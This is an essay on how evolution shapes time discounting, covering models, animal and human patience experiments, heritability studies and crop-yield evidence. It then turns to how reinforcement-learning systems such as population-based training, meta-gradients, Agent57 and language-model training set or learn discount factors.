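Selection favours a discount rate because people who have it leave more descendants, which is no reason to think that later welfare matters less. In the earlier table, raising the share of newborns that move away from a tenth to a half raises the social rate from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. With more people moving away, a canal would still water as many fields in fifty years, for people who need it just as much, but they would be less closely related to the people who dug it. Justifying the higher rate would require arguing that people should care less about those who are not their relatives. That premise does not follow from evolutionary theory, and anyone who accepted it without limit would also have to approve of harming distant groups where selection favours such harm.

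Environmentalists may welcome the finding that selection among groups favours patience, but it does not justify a social discount rate of zero, just as selection among individuals does not justify a high one.

Some philosophers defend premises of this kind. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that duties to people nearer in time are stronger, while acknowledging that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the idea. Lloyd also discusses Andreas Mogensen's argument that people have stronger duties to closer kin, and so may give less weight to later generations. Mogensen's argument uses the same decline in relatedness as Sozou's model, but it rests on a claim about what people owe their families, so it would be no weaker if their patience had evolved in some other way.

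Economists also disagree about the right rate of pure time preference for public projects. *Collective intertemporal choice* (2015) reports a survey in which specialists recommended very different rates.

 Evidence about evolution is unlikely to settle that disagreement, because much of it concerns how to treat future people fairly.

Evolved preferences can still matter to a government that wants to follow its citizens' wishes, but only because citizens have them. Measuring them directly would be more reliable than deriving them from a model of ancestral villages. The models may be more useful for predicting which policies people will support. ProSocial World's *The Evolution of Hyperbolic Discounting*, for example, recommends that policies affecting distant generations draw on people's capacity for cooperation and shared sacrifice. This is advice about how to reach a goal, which people have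 to choose on other grounds.

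## Tests of the models in animals and people

In a standard test of animal patience, a pigeon or a rat chooses between a little food now and more food after a delay of a few seconds. The animal makes this choice many times, so the experimenter can work out which option yields more food over the session. Tannira and Bettencourt report that pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to take the small, immediate reward even when waiting would bring more food overall.

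In 2005 Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser measured how long two kinds of small South American monkey would wait for more food. Each monkey could have two food pellets at once or six after a delay. Cotton-top tamarins waited about 8 seconds for the six, and common marmosets about 14. Apes wait longer. In a 2007 experiment by Rosati and others, chimpanzees waited about two minutes for three times as much food.

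For a tamarin, then, food loses two thirds of its value in 8 seconds. If tamarins die at a rate of 20 per cent a year, the chance of dying in those 8 seconds is about one in 20 million, so the basic result, ρ = g + μ, explains almost none of this impatience. The risk of losing the food does not easily explain it either, because the food would need a two-in-three chance of vanishing within 8 seconds. Behavioural ecologists have tested whether the risk of losing delayed food accounts for animals' impulsiveness, and according to Tannira and Bettencourt they have often found that risk too weak.

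Stevens and his co-workers thought diet explained the difference between the two monkeys better than life history did, though two species are too few to settle the matter. Marmosets eat gum and have to wait for it to ooze from trees, whereas tamarins hunt insects, which escape if not caught quickly.

### Short-sighted rules in natural foraging

The behavioural ecologist David Stephens, with Kerr and Fernández-Juricic, argued in 2004 that animals can be impulsive without discounting at all. Suppose an animal picks whichever option gives more food per second of waiting for it. In a laboratory test, it can have 2 pellets after 5 seconds or 4 pellets after 20, and either way the next choice comes 60 seconds after it has eaten. The animal takes the small reward, which gives 0.4 pellets per second of waiting, over the large one, which gives 0.2. But it would get more food by always choosing the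 large reward, because once the 60 seconds are included, the small reward yields 111 pellets an hour and the large one 180.

Now suppose a bird flies for 60 seconds to reach a bush and finds 2 berries in the first 5 seconds. It can then stay and get 2 more in 15 seconds, or fly to the next bush and get 2 in 65 seconds. A bird following the same rule now stays, and it gets 180 berries an hour. The amounts and times are the same as in the laboratory, but the bird's comparison now includes the flight.

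This works for any numbers. Let τ be the flight time, and let the bird have A₁ berries after t₁ seconds in the bush and A₂ after t₂. Staying gives more food per second than leaving if

(A₂ − A₁)/(t₂ − t₁) > A₁/(τ + t₁)

and this is true exactly when A₂/(τ + t₂) > A₁/(τ + t₁), the condition for staying to give more food in the long run. A short-sighted rule also has an advantage of its own, since animals judge short times more accurately than long ones.

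Stephens and Anderson tested the idea on blue jays in 2001 by offering equivalent choices in both forms. The jays came close to the best long-run intake when they chose whether to stay or leave, but not when they chose between two delayed rewards. As in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, an urge that suits natural conditions leads to poor choices in the laboratory, but this explanation doesn't require rewards to be at risk or to arrive early. If Stephens is right, these experiments show how animals choose between meals and don't estimate ρ.

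### How steeply people discount

Experimenters usually offer people a list of choices, such as 100 coins today or a larger sum in a year, and raise the later sum until the person chooses it. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 estimates from 56 published experiments in the laboratory and the field. The average discount rate was 80 per cent a year and the median was 37 per cent. Estimates ranged from minus 40 per cent to 1,370 per cent.

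Selective publication probably raises that average. An experimenter who finds a negative discount rate will suspect a mistake and may leave it out, whereas an equally mistaken high rate looks believable. The least precise estimates would then tend to be too high, and Matousek and colleagues found that they were higher than the more precise ones. Their main corrections lower the average to between 15 and 33 per cent, and they prefer 33 per cent because it involves the smallest correction. They admit that the pattern could have other causes. Experimenters may design their lists to measure low rates more precisely, and many lists do not allow a negative answer. Only 539 of the estimates came with a standard error, so the rest needed an approximate one.

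A person who needs 133 coins in a year to give up 100 now has a ρ of about 29 per cent. This is seven times the highest hunter-gatherer mortality rate mentioned earlier, 4 per cent, and nearly thirty times the lowest, 1 per cent. Even the 15 per cent estimate gives a ρ of 14 per cent. Correcting for publication bias narrows the gap between the basic result and the experiments, but most of it remains.

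In the collected experiments, people were less patient about health than about money, and more patient about losses than about gains. Discount rates were higher in laboratory experiments than in field experiments, and higher in samples made up only of students than in broader samples. They did not differ systematically between real and hypothetical money.

Evolutionary theory allows different discount rates for different benefits, so a difference between the rates for health and money is not in itself evidence against it. Tannira and Bettencourt show that selection should favour discounting a fixed reduction in the risk of death at the rate m/v, where m is current fertility and v is reproductive value. A woman who has 0.1 daughters a year and a reproductive value of 1.5 should discount such a benefit at 6.7 per cent a year, and a girl too young to have children should not discount it at all.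 However, the difference found in the experiments may have a simpler explanation, which is that people can borrow or save money but cannot move good health from one year to another. Matousek and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind.

Present bias also differs by type of reward. Economists often measure it by a factor β, which multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. A β of 1 means no present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. Any delay therefore cuts the value of money by about 6 per cent and the value of other rewards by about 25 per cent, before exponential discounting. The bias for work was between the biases for money and for things people consume.

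The basic result and the models in which the discount rate depends on age both imply a β of 1. The estimates better fit explanations based on urges or feelings, such as Netzer's or Dasgupta and Maskin's, but don't show which of these is right. The estimate for non-monetary rewards is probably more relevant here, because our ancestors made choices about food and effort long before money existed.

### Patience at different ages

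The 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and others, which found a U-shaped profile of impatience over life, allows a rough comparison with the models:

| Model | Predicted impatience | Agreement with a U |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Low in children, highest in young adults, intermediate later | Poor, especially for children |
| Chu and colleagues | High in children, lowest in early adulthood, then rising | Good |
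| Sozou and Seymour | Lowest in middle age | Good |
| Robson and Samuelson, with shocks that differ by age | Falls gently with age | First half only |
| Mell and colleagues | Falls until growth stops, then equals mortality | First half, and the second if mortality rises |

Chu and colleagues and Sozou and Seymour place the bottom of the U at different ages, so the shape alone cannot decide between them. Age also brings changes that no model of births and deaths includes. A 20-year-old student may take a smaller sum now because the rent is due, while a 45-year-old has savings. The higher discount rates in student samples could therefore reflect a shortage of cash as easily as the impatience Rogers predicts in young adults.

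Young children's impatience is hard to use as a test of these models. In the marshmallow tests, which Growiec and Prettner mention, four-year-olds could have one treat now or two after 15 minutes. Even a discount rate of 50 per cent a year reduces a treat's value by only about a thousandth of one per cent in that time. A child who takes the single treat therefore tells us something about self-control, or about trust in the adult, but very little about the value of food at different ages.

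Tannira and Bettencourt compare mortality with retirement, a decision that takes place over decades. In their model, people retire when their wage growth rate falls to their mortality rate, which predicts retirement between ages 62 and 67, close to what happens in the United States. However, they had to set mortality at age 65 to about 0.7 per cent a year, while life tables give roughly 1 to 1.6 per cent. They also chose the wage curves as an illustration, so the agreement is encouraging at best.

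### After wars and tsunamis

If people inherit a way of adjusting their patience to danger, those who have lived through a disaster might discount the future more, but the evidence is mixed. Voors and others (2012) found steeper discounting among people in Burundi who had been more exposed to violence during the civil war, and Cassar and others (2017) found lasting impatience in Thai villages after the 2004 tsunami. But Callen (2015) found that workers in Sri Lanka affected by the same tsunami had become more patient.

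These studies do not test Robson and Samuelson's theory of shared disasters, which concerns disasters that recurred over many generations, not the effect of a single disaster on its survivors. They also do not isolate the effect of mortality, because a tsunami destroys houses and savings too, and may change whether people trust a stranger to come back with the money. If a survivor comes to expect a 3 per cent yearly risk of death instead of 1 per cent, the basic result implies that the discount rate would rise by at most two percentage points. An experiment would have trouble detecting so small a change, and a large one would need some other explanation.

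### Whether patience is inherited

All the models require children to resemble their parents in patience. Twin studies estimate the heritability of patience, which is the share of the differences between people in a given population that goes with genetic differences. They compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* (Fieder and Huber, 2026) reports that such studies put the heritability of discounting at 46 to 62 per cent.

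Genome studies look for genetic variants associated with discounting. An early study of 23,217 people found one clear association and estimated that common variants together account for about 12 per cent of the differences between people in discounting. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* covers 134,935 people and puts the estimate at 9.85 per cent. It links 11 regions of the genome to discounting, but the association found in the earlier study did not replicate. The participants, all of European ancestry, had answered 27 questions about choosing between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, according to *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults*.

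The same genetic tendencies seem to matter before adulthood, since a genetic score built from the adult results also correlates with discounting in preadolescents. In a separate analysis of 5,548 children aged 9 and 10, *Genome‐Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (Deng, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) estimated heritability at 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true figure could be close to zero or near 40 per cent.

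The assumption that patience is inherited therefore holds reasonably well, at least for answers to questions about money. This does not show that selection produced the average level of patience, because many heritable traits have little effect on how many children people have. And if selection had strongly favoured a single discount rate for a long time, we might expect less genetic variation to remain.

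Fieder and Huber come closest to observing selection directly. They assigned a genetic score for impatience to 2,713 men and 2,980 women connected with a long-running study of Wisconsin high-school graduates. Nearly all of these people were born in the late 1930s. Those with higher scores had their first child earlier. Each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with about 2 per cent more children for women and 1 per cent more for men, but neither difference was statistically significant. If both differences were real and lasted, the average score would rise by about 0.017 standard deviations per generation, or 0.4 over 25 generations.

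Impatience may therefore have been spreading in this group. In a growing population, earlier births would add to its advantage. But the score may reflect schooling more than impatience. It accounted for 4.5 to 4.7 per cent of the differences in years of education, almost as much as a score designed to predict education, which accounted for about 5 per cent. The study had no measure of how its participants discounted future rewards. Modern contraception and long schooling also make twentieth-century Wisconsin a poor guide to selection among foragers.

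### Crop yields and long-term orientation

Galor and Özak asked whether people today are more patient where farming rewarded their ancestors more for waiting. For each square of land of about 100 square kilometres, they estimated how many calories a hectare could yield from climate alone, without irrigation or modern inputs. They didn't use actual harvests because patient people may farm better. They then took the highest-yielding crop available in each square before 1500 and recorded how long it takes to grow.

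They compared these yields with Hofstede's index of Long-Term Orientation, which runs from 0 to 100 and covers perseverance and thrift, across 87 countries. After controlling for continent, latitude, terrain, access to water and the date when farming began, they found that countries with higher yields scored higher on the index. For yields from all crops available today, each standard deviation in yield went with a difference of about 9 points. The difference rose to 13 points, about half a standard deviation of the index, when they assigned each country the yields of the places its people's ancestors came from. When they included both measures together, only the ancestral one predicted the index.

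The exchange of crops between the Old and New Worlds after 1500 provides something like an experiment. Maize or potatoes raised a region's potential yield only where they could produce more calories than the best existing crop. Galor and Özak assume that the size of this gain was effectively random among places with similar earlier yields and growing times. A gain one standard deviation larger was associated with a score about 10 points higher on the index, and the earlier yield still had an effect of similar size.

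Fertile land might have attracted patient people rather than made people patient. If so, the new crops should have had a stronger effect where there was more migration. But the effect was at least as strong in the Old World, where fewer people had come from other continents. This is evidence against such selective migration after 1500, but weaker evidence against it in the thousands of years before.

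The study of migrants' children addresses another possibility, that people's answers reflect something about the place where they live. It asked 2,584 people in Europe, all born in the country where they lived but with at least one parent from abroad, whether they generally planned for the future or took each day as it came. Among people in the same host country, a one-standard-deviation higher yield before 1500 in the parent's country was associated with answers 2 to 3 points more future-oriented on a 100-point scale, and 5 to 6 points when both parents came from the same country. In the United States, migrants' children whose parents came from higher-yield countries were less likely to smoke.

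The gain from new crops, however, had no significant effect on these migrants' long-term orientation. It was associated with a probability of saving for old age about 3 percentage points higher, and controlling for orientation hardly changed that figure. This fits poorly with the view that the crops led people to save by making them more patient.

Comparisons within countries are also weaker. In the World Values Survey, with 217,953 respondents, people were counted as long-term oriented if they listed thrift among the most important qualities for children to learn. When Galor and Özak compared people within the same country, the effect of yield on individuals shrank to roughly a tenth of its size. They attribute this to migration between regions, which leaves many people living far from where their ancestors farmed. When they used regional averages, weighting larger regions more heavily,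 an effect of about 3 percentage points remained. They may well be right about migration, but unmeasured differences between countries would produce the same pattern.

### Genes, culture or learning

Galor and Özak conclude that the effect is passed on through culture. The results for migrants suggest that people bring something with them, but parents pass on both genes and habits. Comparing adopted children with children raised by their biological parents would help separate the two, but this study does not make that comparison.

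The timing gives some support to a cultural explanation over a genetic one. Only 18 to 25 generations passed between the arrival of the new crops and the decline of farming, which Galor and Özak call a short but not implausible time for genetic change. If planters had 5 per cent more surviving children than others, and every child took after its parents, planters would grow from 10 to 23 per cent of the population in 20 generations. Genetic change would be slower, because genes account for only part of the differences in patience. People can learn a habit within one lifetime, and migrants' habits often change in a few generations.

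Even if culture is responsible, it may not have spread by selection. Farmers who learn from good harvests to wait, and teach their children to do the same, would produce the same correlation without having more children than their neighbours. Showing selection would require evidence that patient people left more descendants. The study makes it likely that past farming conditions are related to present attitudes, but it cannot confirm a particular evolved discount rate, because its three measures of orientation (a national index, a question about planning and a question about thrift) cannot be converted into a value of ρ.

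### What choices over money can reveal

Experiments with money yield a value of ρ only with further assumptions. Most of these experiments assume that each extra coin is worth as much as the last. Under that assumption, someone indifferent between 100 coins now and 133 in a year discounts satisfaction at 29 per cent a year. If satisfaction instead rises with the square root of the prize, the same choice implies a rate of 14 per cent.

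Borrowing is a more serious problem, because someone who can borrow at 10 per cent should never take 100 coins now over 133 in a year, however impatient they are. They could borrow 120 today and repay the loan from the later payment. People who take the 100 may be unable to borrow, may doubt that the later payment will come, or may not connect the experiment with the rest of their finances. Some experimenters delay both payments so that both involve the same trouble and risk, but this doesn't solve the borrowing problem.

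Choices also depend on how fast people expect a reward to grow or spoil. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that this may help explain why discount rates measured in the laboratory poorly predict behaviour outside it. Laboratory experiments are better suited to comparing people who face the same choices and have similar access to credit.

Models of whole economies use much lower rates, typically about 5 per cent a year. Growiec and Prettner contrast this with the experimental figure of 33 per cent, and suggest that individual preferences may not combine in a simple way into a rate for the whole economy. The 5 per cent rate is close to what the evolutionary models can explain, but economists choose it partly to match interest rates and the amount of capital. Patient people save more and so own more of that capital. A rate that fits the economy's total wealth may therefore describe its richest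 savers better than it describes the average person, let alone the average forager.

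## Discount factors chosen by meta-learning and population-based training

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its designer usually sets its discount factor, γ, by hand before learning starts, much as some economists set a discount rate to match interest rates. In some systems, however, an outer process tries different values of γ and keeps those that lead to high scores. In these systems, γ resembles an inherited trait and the score resembles fitness, so we can see what degree of patience the search favours.

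### The discount factor and its horizon

At each step t, the agent tries to maximise its expected return,

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where R is the reward it receives at a step. If it received one unit at every step for ever, the return would be 1/(1−γ). This is the effective horizon, the number of undiscounted steps that would be worth as much. With γ close to 1, a reward one full horizon away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. The discount rate per step is ρ = −ln γ, and the effect is the same as if the agent had a chance of 1−γ of dying at every step.

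Researchers often compare agents on 57 old Atari video games, in which an agent usually acts 15 times a second:

| γ | Discount rate per step | Effective horizon | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.0 per cent | 100 steps | 7 seconds |
| 0.995 | 0.5 per cent | 200 steps | 13 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 per cent | 10,000 steps | 11 minutes |

In a task that never ends, the discount factor γ has to be below 1 to keep the return finite. A game that ends does not need a discount, and researchers report its total points without one, but they still train most agents with γ below 1.

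The choice of discount factor, γ, affects an agent's performance a good deal. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, started from an agent called IMPALA, whose designers had set γ to 0.99. With that setting, IMPALA's median score over the 57 games was 192, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. Changing γ to 0.995 by hand raised the median to 257.

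### Early schemes

The simplest alternative to a fixed γ is to change it on a schedule. Xu and colleagues cite Prokhorov and Wunsch (1997), who recommended starting γ at zero and raising it only once the agent had learned something. Many algorithms learn faster with a lower γ, but an agent that stays at a low value never learns to plan ahead.

Kenji Doya proposed in 2002 that the brain has a similar control. In his theory, the chemical messenger serotonin sets how far ahead an animal looks, while other messengers set how fast it learns and how randomly it acts. In 2003, Schweighofer and Doya turned the idea into an algorithm that adds small random changes to γ and the other settings, then compares recent average reward with the average over a longer period. If the recent average is higher, the settings move in the direction of the changes. The same year, Eriksson, Capi and Doya used a genetic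 algorithm, which copies and mutates the best candidates, to find learning settings for simulated foraging robots.

These studies show that a search can find workable settings, but they used small tasks, so they give little evidence of how much a search gains in harder problems. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* that biological reinforcement learning works on several timescales at once, so the brain may not have a single γ to adjust.

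### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, made the comparison with evolution much closer. Their method trains a few dozen agents in parallel, each with its own neural network and its own settings. It repeats four steps:

1. Each agent learns for a while, typically one to ten million steps.
2. The method scores each agent by its average reward over its last ten games.
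3. An agent in the bottom fifth discards its network and settings and copies those of a randomly chosen agent in the top fifth.
4. The copy's settings change at random, for example by a factor of 0.8 or 1.2.

The last step needs care when applied to γ, because 1.2 times 0.99 is more than 1. A search can scale the horizon instead, so that a horizon of 100 steps becomes 80 or 120, giving a γ of 0.9875 or 0.9917.

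Jaderberg and colleagues tuned learning rates and some other settings, but not γ. Compared with a random search that used equally many agents, this raised average scores from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance on a set of three-dimensional tasks, and from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games. Agents trained from the start with the final settings did worse, so much of the benefit came from changing the settings during training.

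γ did evolve in simulated football. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 agents to play two against two. A match lasted up to 45 seconds, or 900 decisions, and ended at the first goal. Fitness was a rating based on match results. An agent became a candidate for replacement if its expected chance of beating another agent fell below 47 per cent.

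As training went on, the population's γ rose and its learning rate fell. Liu and colleagues then gave each kind of reward its own γ. Besides the reward for scoring, agents earned small rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. The horizon lengthened for goals and for moving the ball forward, but became short for running to the ball. This makes sense because a player can learn to run to the ball from what happens in the next second, whereas the benefit of a pass may take much longer to appear.

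Agents with separate discount factors reached a given level of performance after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion. They were slightly weaker in the end against a fixed set of opponents, but had the highest rating in a tournament among all the trained agents. These agents also had separate value estimates for each reward, and the main comparison let several settings evolve at once. The experiment therefore shows which way γ moved, but not how much letting it evolve improved performance.

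A small population can search only a limited number of settings. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), a population of 16 seemed to struggle once extra rewards added more settings to tune. Population-based training is also greedy, because it keeps whatever scores best at the moment. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, and that population-based training can do worse than them. It might likewise discard a long horizon that slows learning at first and improves scores only later.

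### Meta-gradients

Xu and colleagues adjust γ within the life of a single agent. The agent first updates its network, whose parameters we call θ, using its current γ. This gives new parameters θ′. The method then measures how well θ′ does on fresh experience, and calculates how that result would have changed if γ had been slightly different. It changes γ by

Δγ = β × (∂J′/∂θ′) × (dθ′/dγ)

where J′ is the performance on the fresh experience and β sets the size of the change. The last factor is the effect of γ on what the agent learned, and the one before it is the effect of what it learned on performance.

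For example, suppose an agent can take 1 coin now or 2 coins a step later. It waits with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at zero, so it waits half the time. With a γ of 0.4, the later coins are worth only 0.8, and one update with a learning rate of 1 lowers θ to −0.05. Raising γ by 0.01 would have made θ′ higher by 0.005, so dθ′/dγ is 0.5. The outer measure J′ uses its own discount factor, here 0.99, which makes the later coins worth 1.98, so dJ′/dθ′ is 0.245. Multiplying the two derivatives gives 0.12, so with a β of 1, γ rises from 0.4 to 0.52. The later coins are now worth 1.04, so the next update makes the agent more willing to wait.

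On the Atari games, the method gave these median scores, in per cent of human performance:

| Where games start | Discount factor in the outer measure | γ fixed at that value | γ learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points taken from human play | 0.99 | 144 | 233 |
| Points taken from human play | 0.995 | 212 | 268 |
| The beginning, after some idle moves | 0.99 | 192 | 281 |
| The beginning, after some idle moves | 0.995 | 257 | 276 |

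The learned γ differed between games and kept changing during training. Agents that learned γ scored 89 points higher than an agent with γ fixed at 0.99, but only 18 to 56 points higher than one with γ fixed at 0.995. A better fixed value would therefore have produced much of the apparent gain over the original agent.

Changing γ also makes an agent's estimates of future reward out of date, because they depend on γ. Xu and colleagues solved this by giving the network the current γ as an input. Without that input, the median score in the second row of the table was 183, below the 212 of the agent with a fixed γ.

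A person still had to choose the discount factor in the outer measure, and in these experiments it was 0.99 or 0.995. The method finds the γ that helps the agent learn to do well by that measure. It also looks only a short way ahead in training. According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), work of this kind usually judges γ after a single update, although some later methods that look several updates ahead have done better.

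### Agent57

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It learns 32 styles of play at once. Each combines a discount factor γ between 0.99 and 0.9999 with a degree of curiosity, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The most curious styles have the shortest horizons.

Before each game, a selector picks one style. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it favours styles with high average scores over the last 160 games, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The score is the undiscounted total of points in the game, although the agent itself learns from discounted rewards.

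The selector's choice of style depended on the game. In *Skiing*, where the player learns the penalty for missed gates only at the end of the run, it soon consistently chose a high γ. In *Hero* it generally chose a low γ and high curiosity throughout. In four other games, including *Gravitar* and *Beam Rider*, it began with short horizons and moved to longer ones as the agent improved. Since γ and curiosity are paired, some of that shift may reflect a declining need to explore.

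In a second experiment, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added the selector to an older agent, R2D2, which has no curiosity reward, so the styles differed only in γ. With the selector, R2D2 beat the human benchmark in 54 games instead of 52, and its median score rose from 1,458 to 2,358 per cent of human performance. On ten especially difficult games, the average score rose by nearly 20 points when each game's score was capped at 100 per cent.

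No fixed value could achieve the same result. R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999 beat the human benchmark in *Skiing*, but overall that value made learning unstable and lowered final scores. Even in *Skiing*, a patient agent needs a great deal of data, because returns over such a long horizon vary widely. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score in that game.

### Why a search may prefer a shorter horizon

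If the final score is undiscounted, a search in the coin example would push γ all the way to 1, because the higher γ is, the faster the agent learns to wait. But nothing in that example is random and the agent makes no errors about the future, so the result may not hold in other settings.

Suppose instead that an agent can take 1 unit now or 3 units after 20 steps. Whichever it takes, each of the next 200 steps also brings a random reward with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The agent tries both options equally often, averages the discounted returns and keeps the option with the higher average. The right choice is the 3 units, and the table gives the probability that the agent chooses it.

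| γ | Value now of the 3 units | Right choice after 25 tries of each | Right choice after 400 tries of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 69 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 0.99 | 2.45 | 77 per cent | over 99 per cent |
| 0.95 | 1.08 | 53 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 14 per cent | 0 per cent |

A γ of 0.99 beats a γ of 1 because it removes much of the noise from distant steps while hardly reducing the value of the 3 units. This advantage shrinks with more data, since averaging also removes the noise. A γ of 0.90 reduces the noise further but makes the agent value the wrong option more highly, and with more data it chooses that option more consistently.

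In one test by Xu and colleagues, an agent predicts the total reward in a sequence where steps with a small, certain reward alternate with steps whose reward is pure noise. They let the discount factor γ differ between the two kinds of step and judged the predictions against undiscounted totals. Their method learned a high γ for the steps with a certain reward and a low γ for the noisy steps.

A shorter horizon can also help an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of its world. Suppose an agent can pay 5 units for a machine that produces 0.2 units per step. The machine has a 5 per cent chance of breaking permanently after each step, so on average it produces only 4 units and is not worth buying. If the agent has watched one machine for only ten steps, there is a 60 per cent chance that it saw no breakdown, and it may then conclude that machines last for ever. With that belief, it will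 buy one if its horizon is longer than 25 steps. With a γ of 0.95, it values the output at 4 units and does not buy, because the discount matches the risk missing from its model. If the machine really did last for ever, the same γ would make the agent miss a good investment.

Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis gave a general account of this effect in 2015. An agent with a γ of zero takes the largest immediate reward, so errors in predicting later events do not affect its choice. As γ rises, more plans could be the best, and a bad plan is more likely to look best by chance when data is limited. They proved an upper bound on the resulting loss with two parts, one from ignoring distant rewards, which falls as γ rises, and one from errors in the model, which grows. More data shrinks the second part, so the best γ for planning moves closer to the one used for evaluation.

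Statisticians call this regularisation, which means accepting a simpler answer to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. It may also explain why γ tended to rise during training in the football and Atari experiments. An agent's early estimates are poor, so looking far ahead mostly adds error. A longer horizon becomes useful as the estimates improve.

### Learned update rules

After 2018, researchers began to let the outer process choose more than γ. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaced the whole formula for the return with a neural network trained with meta-gradients. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) set out to learn the agent's complete update rule from data.

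The most successful system of this kind is Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). A large population of agents plays many different games, and all of them use one shared network as their learning rule. The network starts out random, and meta-gradients adjust it so that the agents perform better. The finished rule matched or beat the best human-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, including games not used to train it.

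Such a rule need not contain γ as a separate number. If it has a consistent level of patience, that patience is spread over the weights of a network. Oh and colleagues found that the rule's internal predictions concern events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards. To express its patience as a discount rate, researchers would have to offer agents trained with it a choice between earlier and later rewards, as experimenters do with pigeons.

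What the rule learns about distant rewards depends on the experience it is trained on. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) repeated the procedure on a small scale with 16 randomly generated games. Each game lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step. Each agent was replaced after a set lifetime of 100,000 to a million steps. New agents trained with the finished rule did better than agents trained with the random starting rule on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people. But on those six, they did worse than DQN, a standard algorithm with γ fixed at 0.99.

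One of the six was *Acrobot*, in which an agent must build up momentum before it can reach its goal. Agents using the learned rule almost never succeeded after 500,000 steps, but four out of five did after 4 million. Gaspard suggests that short games with constant rewards may have offered few examples that required planning far ahead. The experiment ran the discovery process only once, so the weakness could also come from too little training.

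Agents may also use a learned rule in a different setting from the one that produced it. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines the released DiscoRL rule in teams whose other members are still learning, which its original training did not include. Researchers also still use meta-gradients to adjust single numbers. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses them to set a coefficient other than γ in the agent's training objective.

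### Language models

Hardly anyone searches for γ when training language models, now the most commercially important use of reinforcement learning. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training systems set it to 1. Each step is one token, a word or part of a word, and the model often receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. With a γ of 1, a correct answer is worth the same whatever its length, whereas with a γ of 0.999, a correct answer of 200 tokens would be worth 0.82 and one of 1,000 tokens 0.37.

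Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used this effect to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. They discounted only the reward for correctness, and based the discount only on the number of reasoning tokens. On several sets of mathematics problems, the models wrote much less than models trained without a discount and were just as accurate.

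Their theory explains when this should work. If a way of answering is correct with probability p and its correct answers have an average length of L tokens, its discounted score is about

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

when γ is very close to 1. Accuracy then decides first, and length decides between equally accurate ways of answering. Ayoub and colleagues prove that for any finite set of options there is some γ below 1 above which this holds.

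Suppose a model could reach 80 per cent accuracy with 1,000 tokens, 80 per cent with 700, or 78 per cent with 500. If the score is accuracy multiplied by γ for each token, 700-token answers score higher than 1,000-token answers at any γ below 1. At 0.9999, the 700-token answers score highest, with 0.746 against 0.742 for the 500-token answers. At 0.999, the 500-token answers score highest, with 0.47 against 0.40, despite being less accurate. The best length changes at a γ of about 0.99987, but in practice nobody knows this threshold in advance.

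The discount could also vary from token to token. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) lowers γ after tokens the model was uncertain about, so that what follows an uncertain passage has less influence on training. People write this formula and choose its strength. Discounting in language models is currently used to save computation or stabilize training, and no outer search has selected it.

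### Where the likeness to natural selection holds

Population-based training has the main features of natural selection. Agents differ in γ, copies inherit it with small changes, and values that lead to better scores spread. What an agent pursues is also separate from what gets it copied. A football agent learns from discounted rewards for running and scoring, but other agents copy it because it wins matches. Similarly, an animal can inherit a taste for food without caring how many descendants it has. Stephens's short-sighted birds get the most food in the long run by comparing only immediate rates, much as an agent can earn the most points with a γ below 1.

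Inheritance works differently, though, because a copy receives everything the other agent has learned as well as its settings. Jaderberg and colleagues compare their method to Lamarckian algorithms, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired. A γ can therefore spread because the agent using it made a lucky discovery.

The reason for discounting differs too. In the basic result, ρ = g + μ, discounting comes from population growth and mortality, so even an animal that knew every risk exactly would discount births at that rate. Neither growth nor mortality operates inside a football match, where an agent that wins with a goal in the fifth second gains no more in the rankings than one that wins in the fortieth. γ stays below 1 because learning is noisy, slow or based on a poor model. With unlimited data and perfect learning, a search that selects on undiscounted scores would not favor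 γ below 1.

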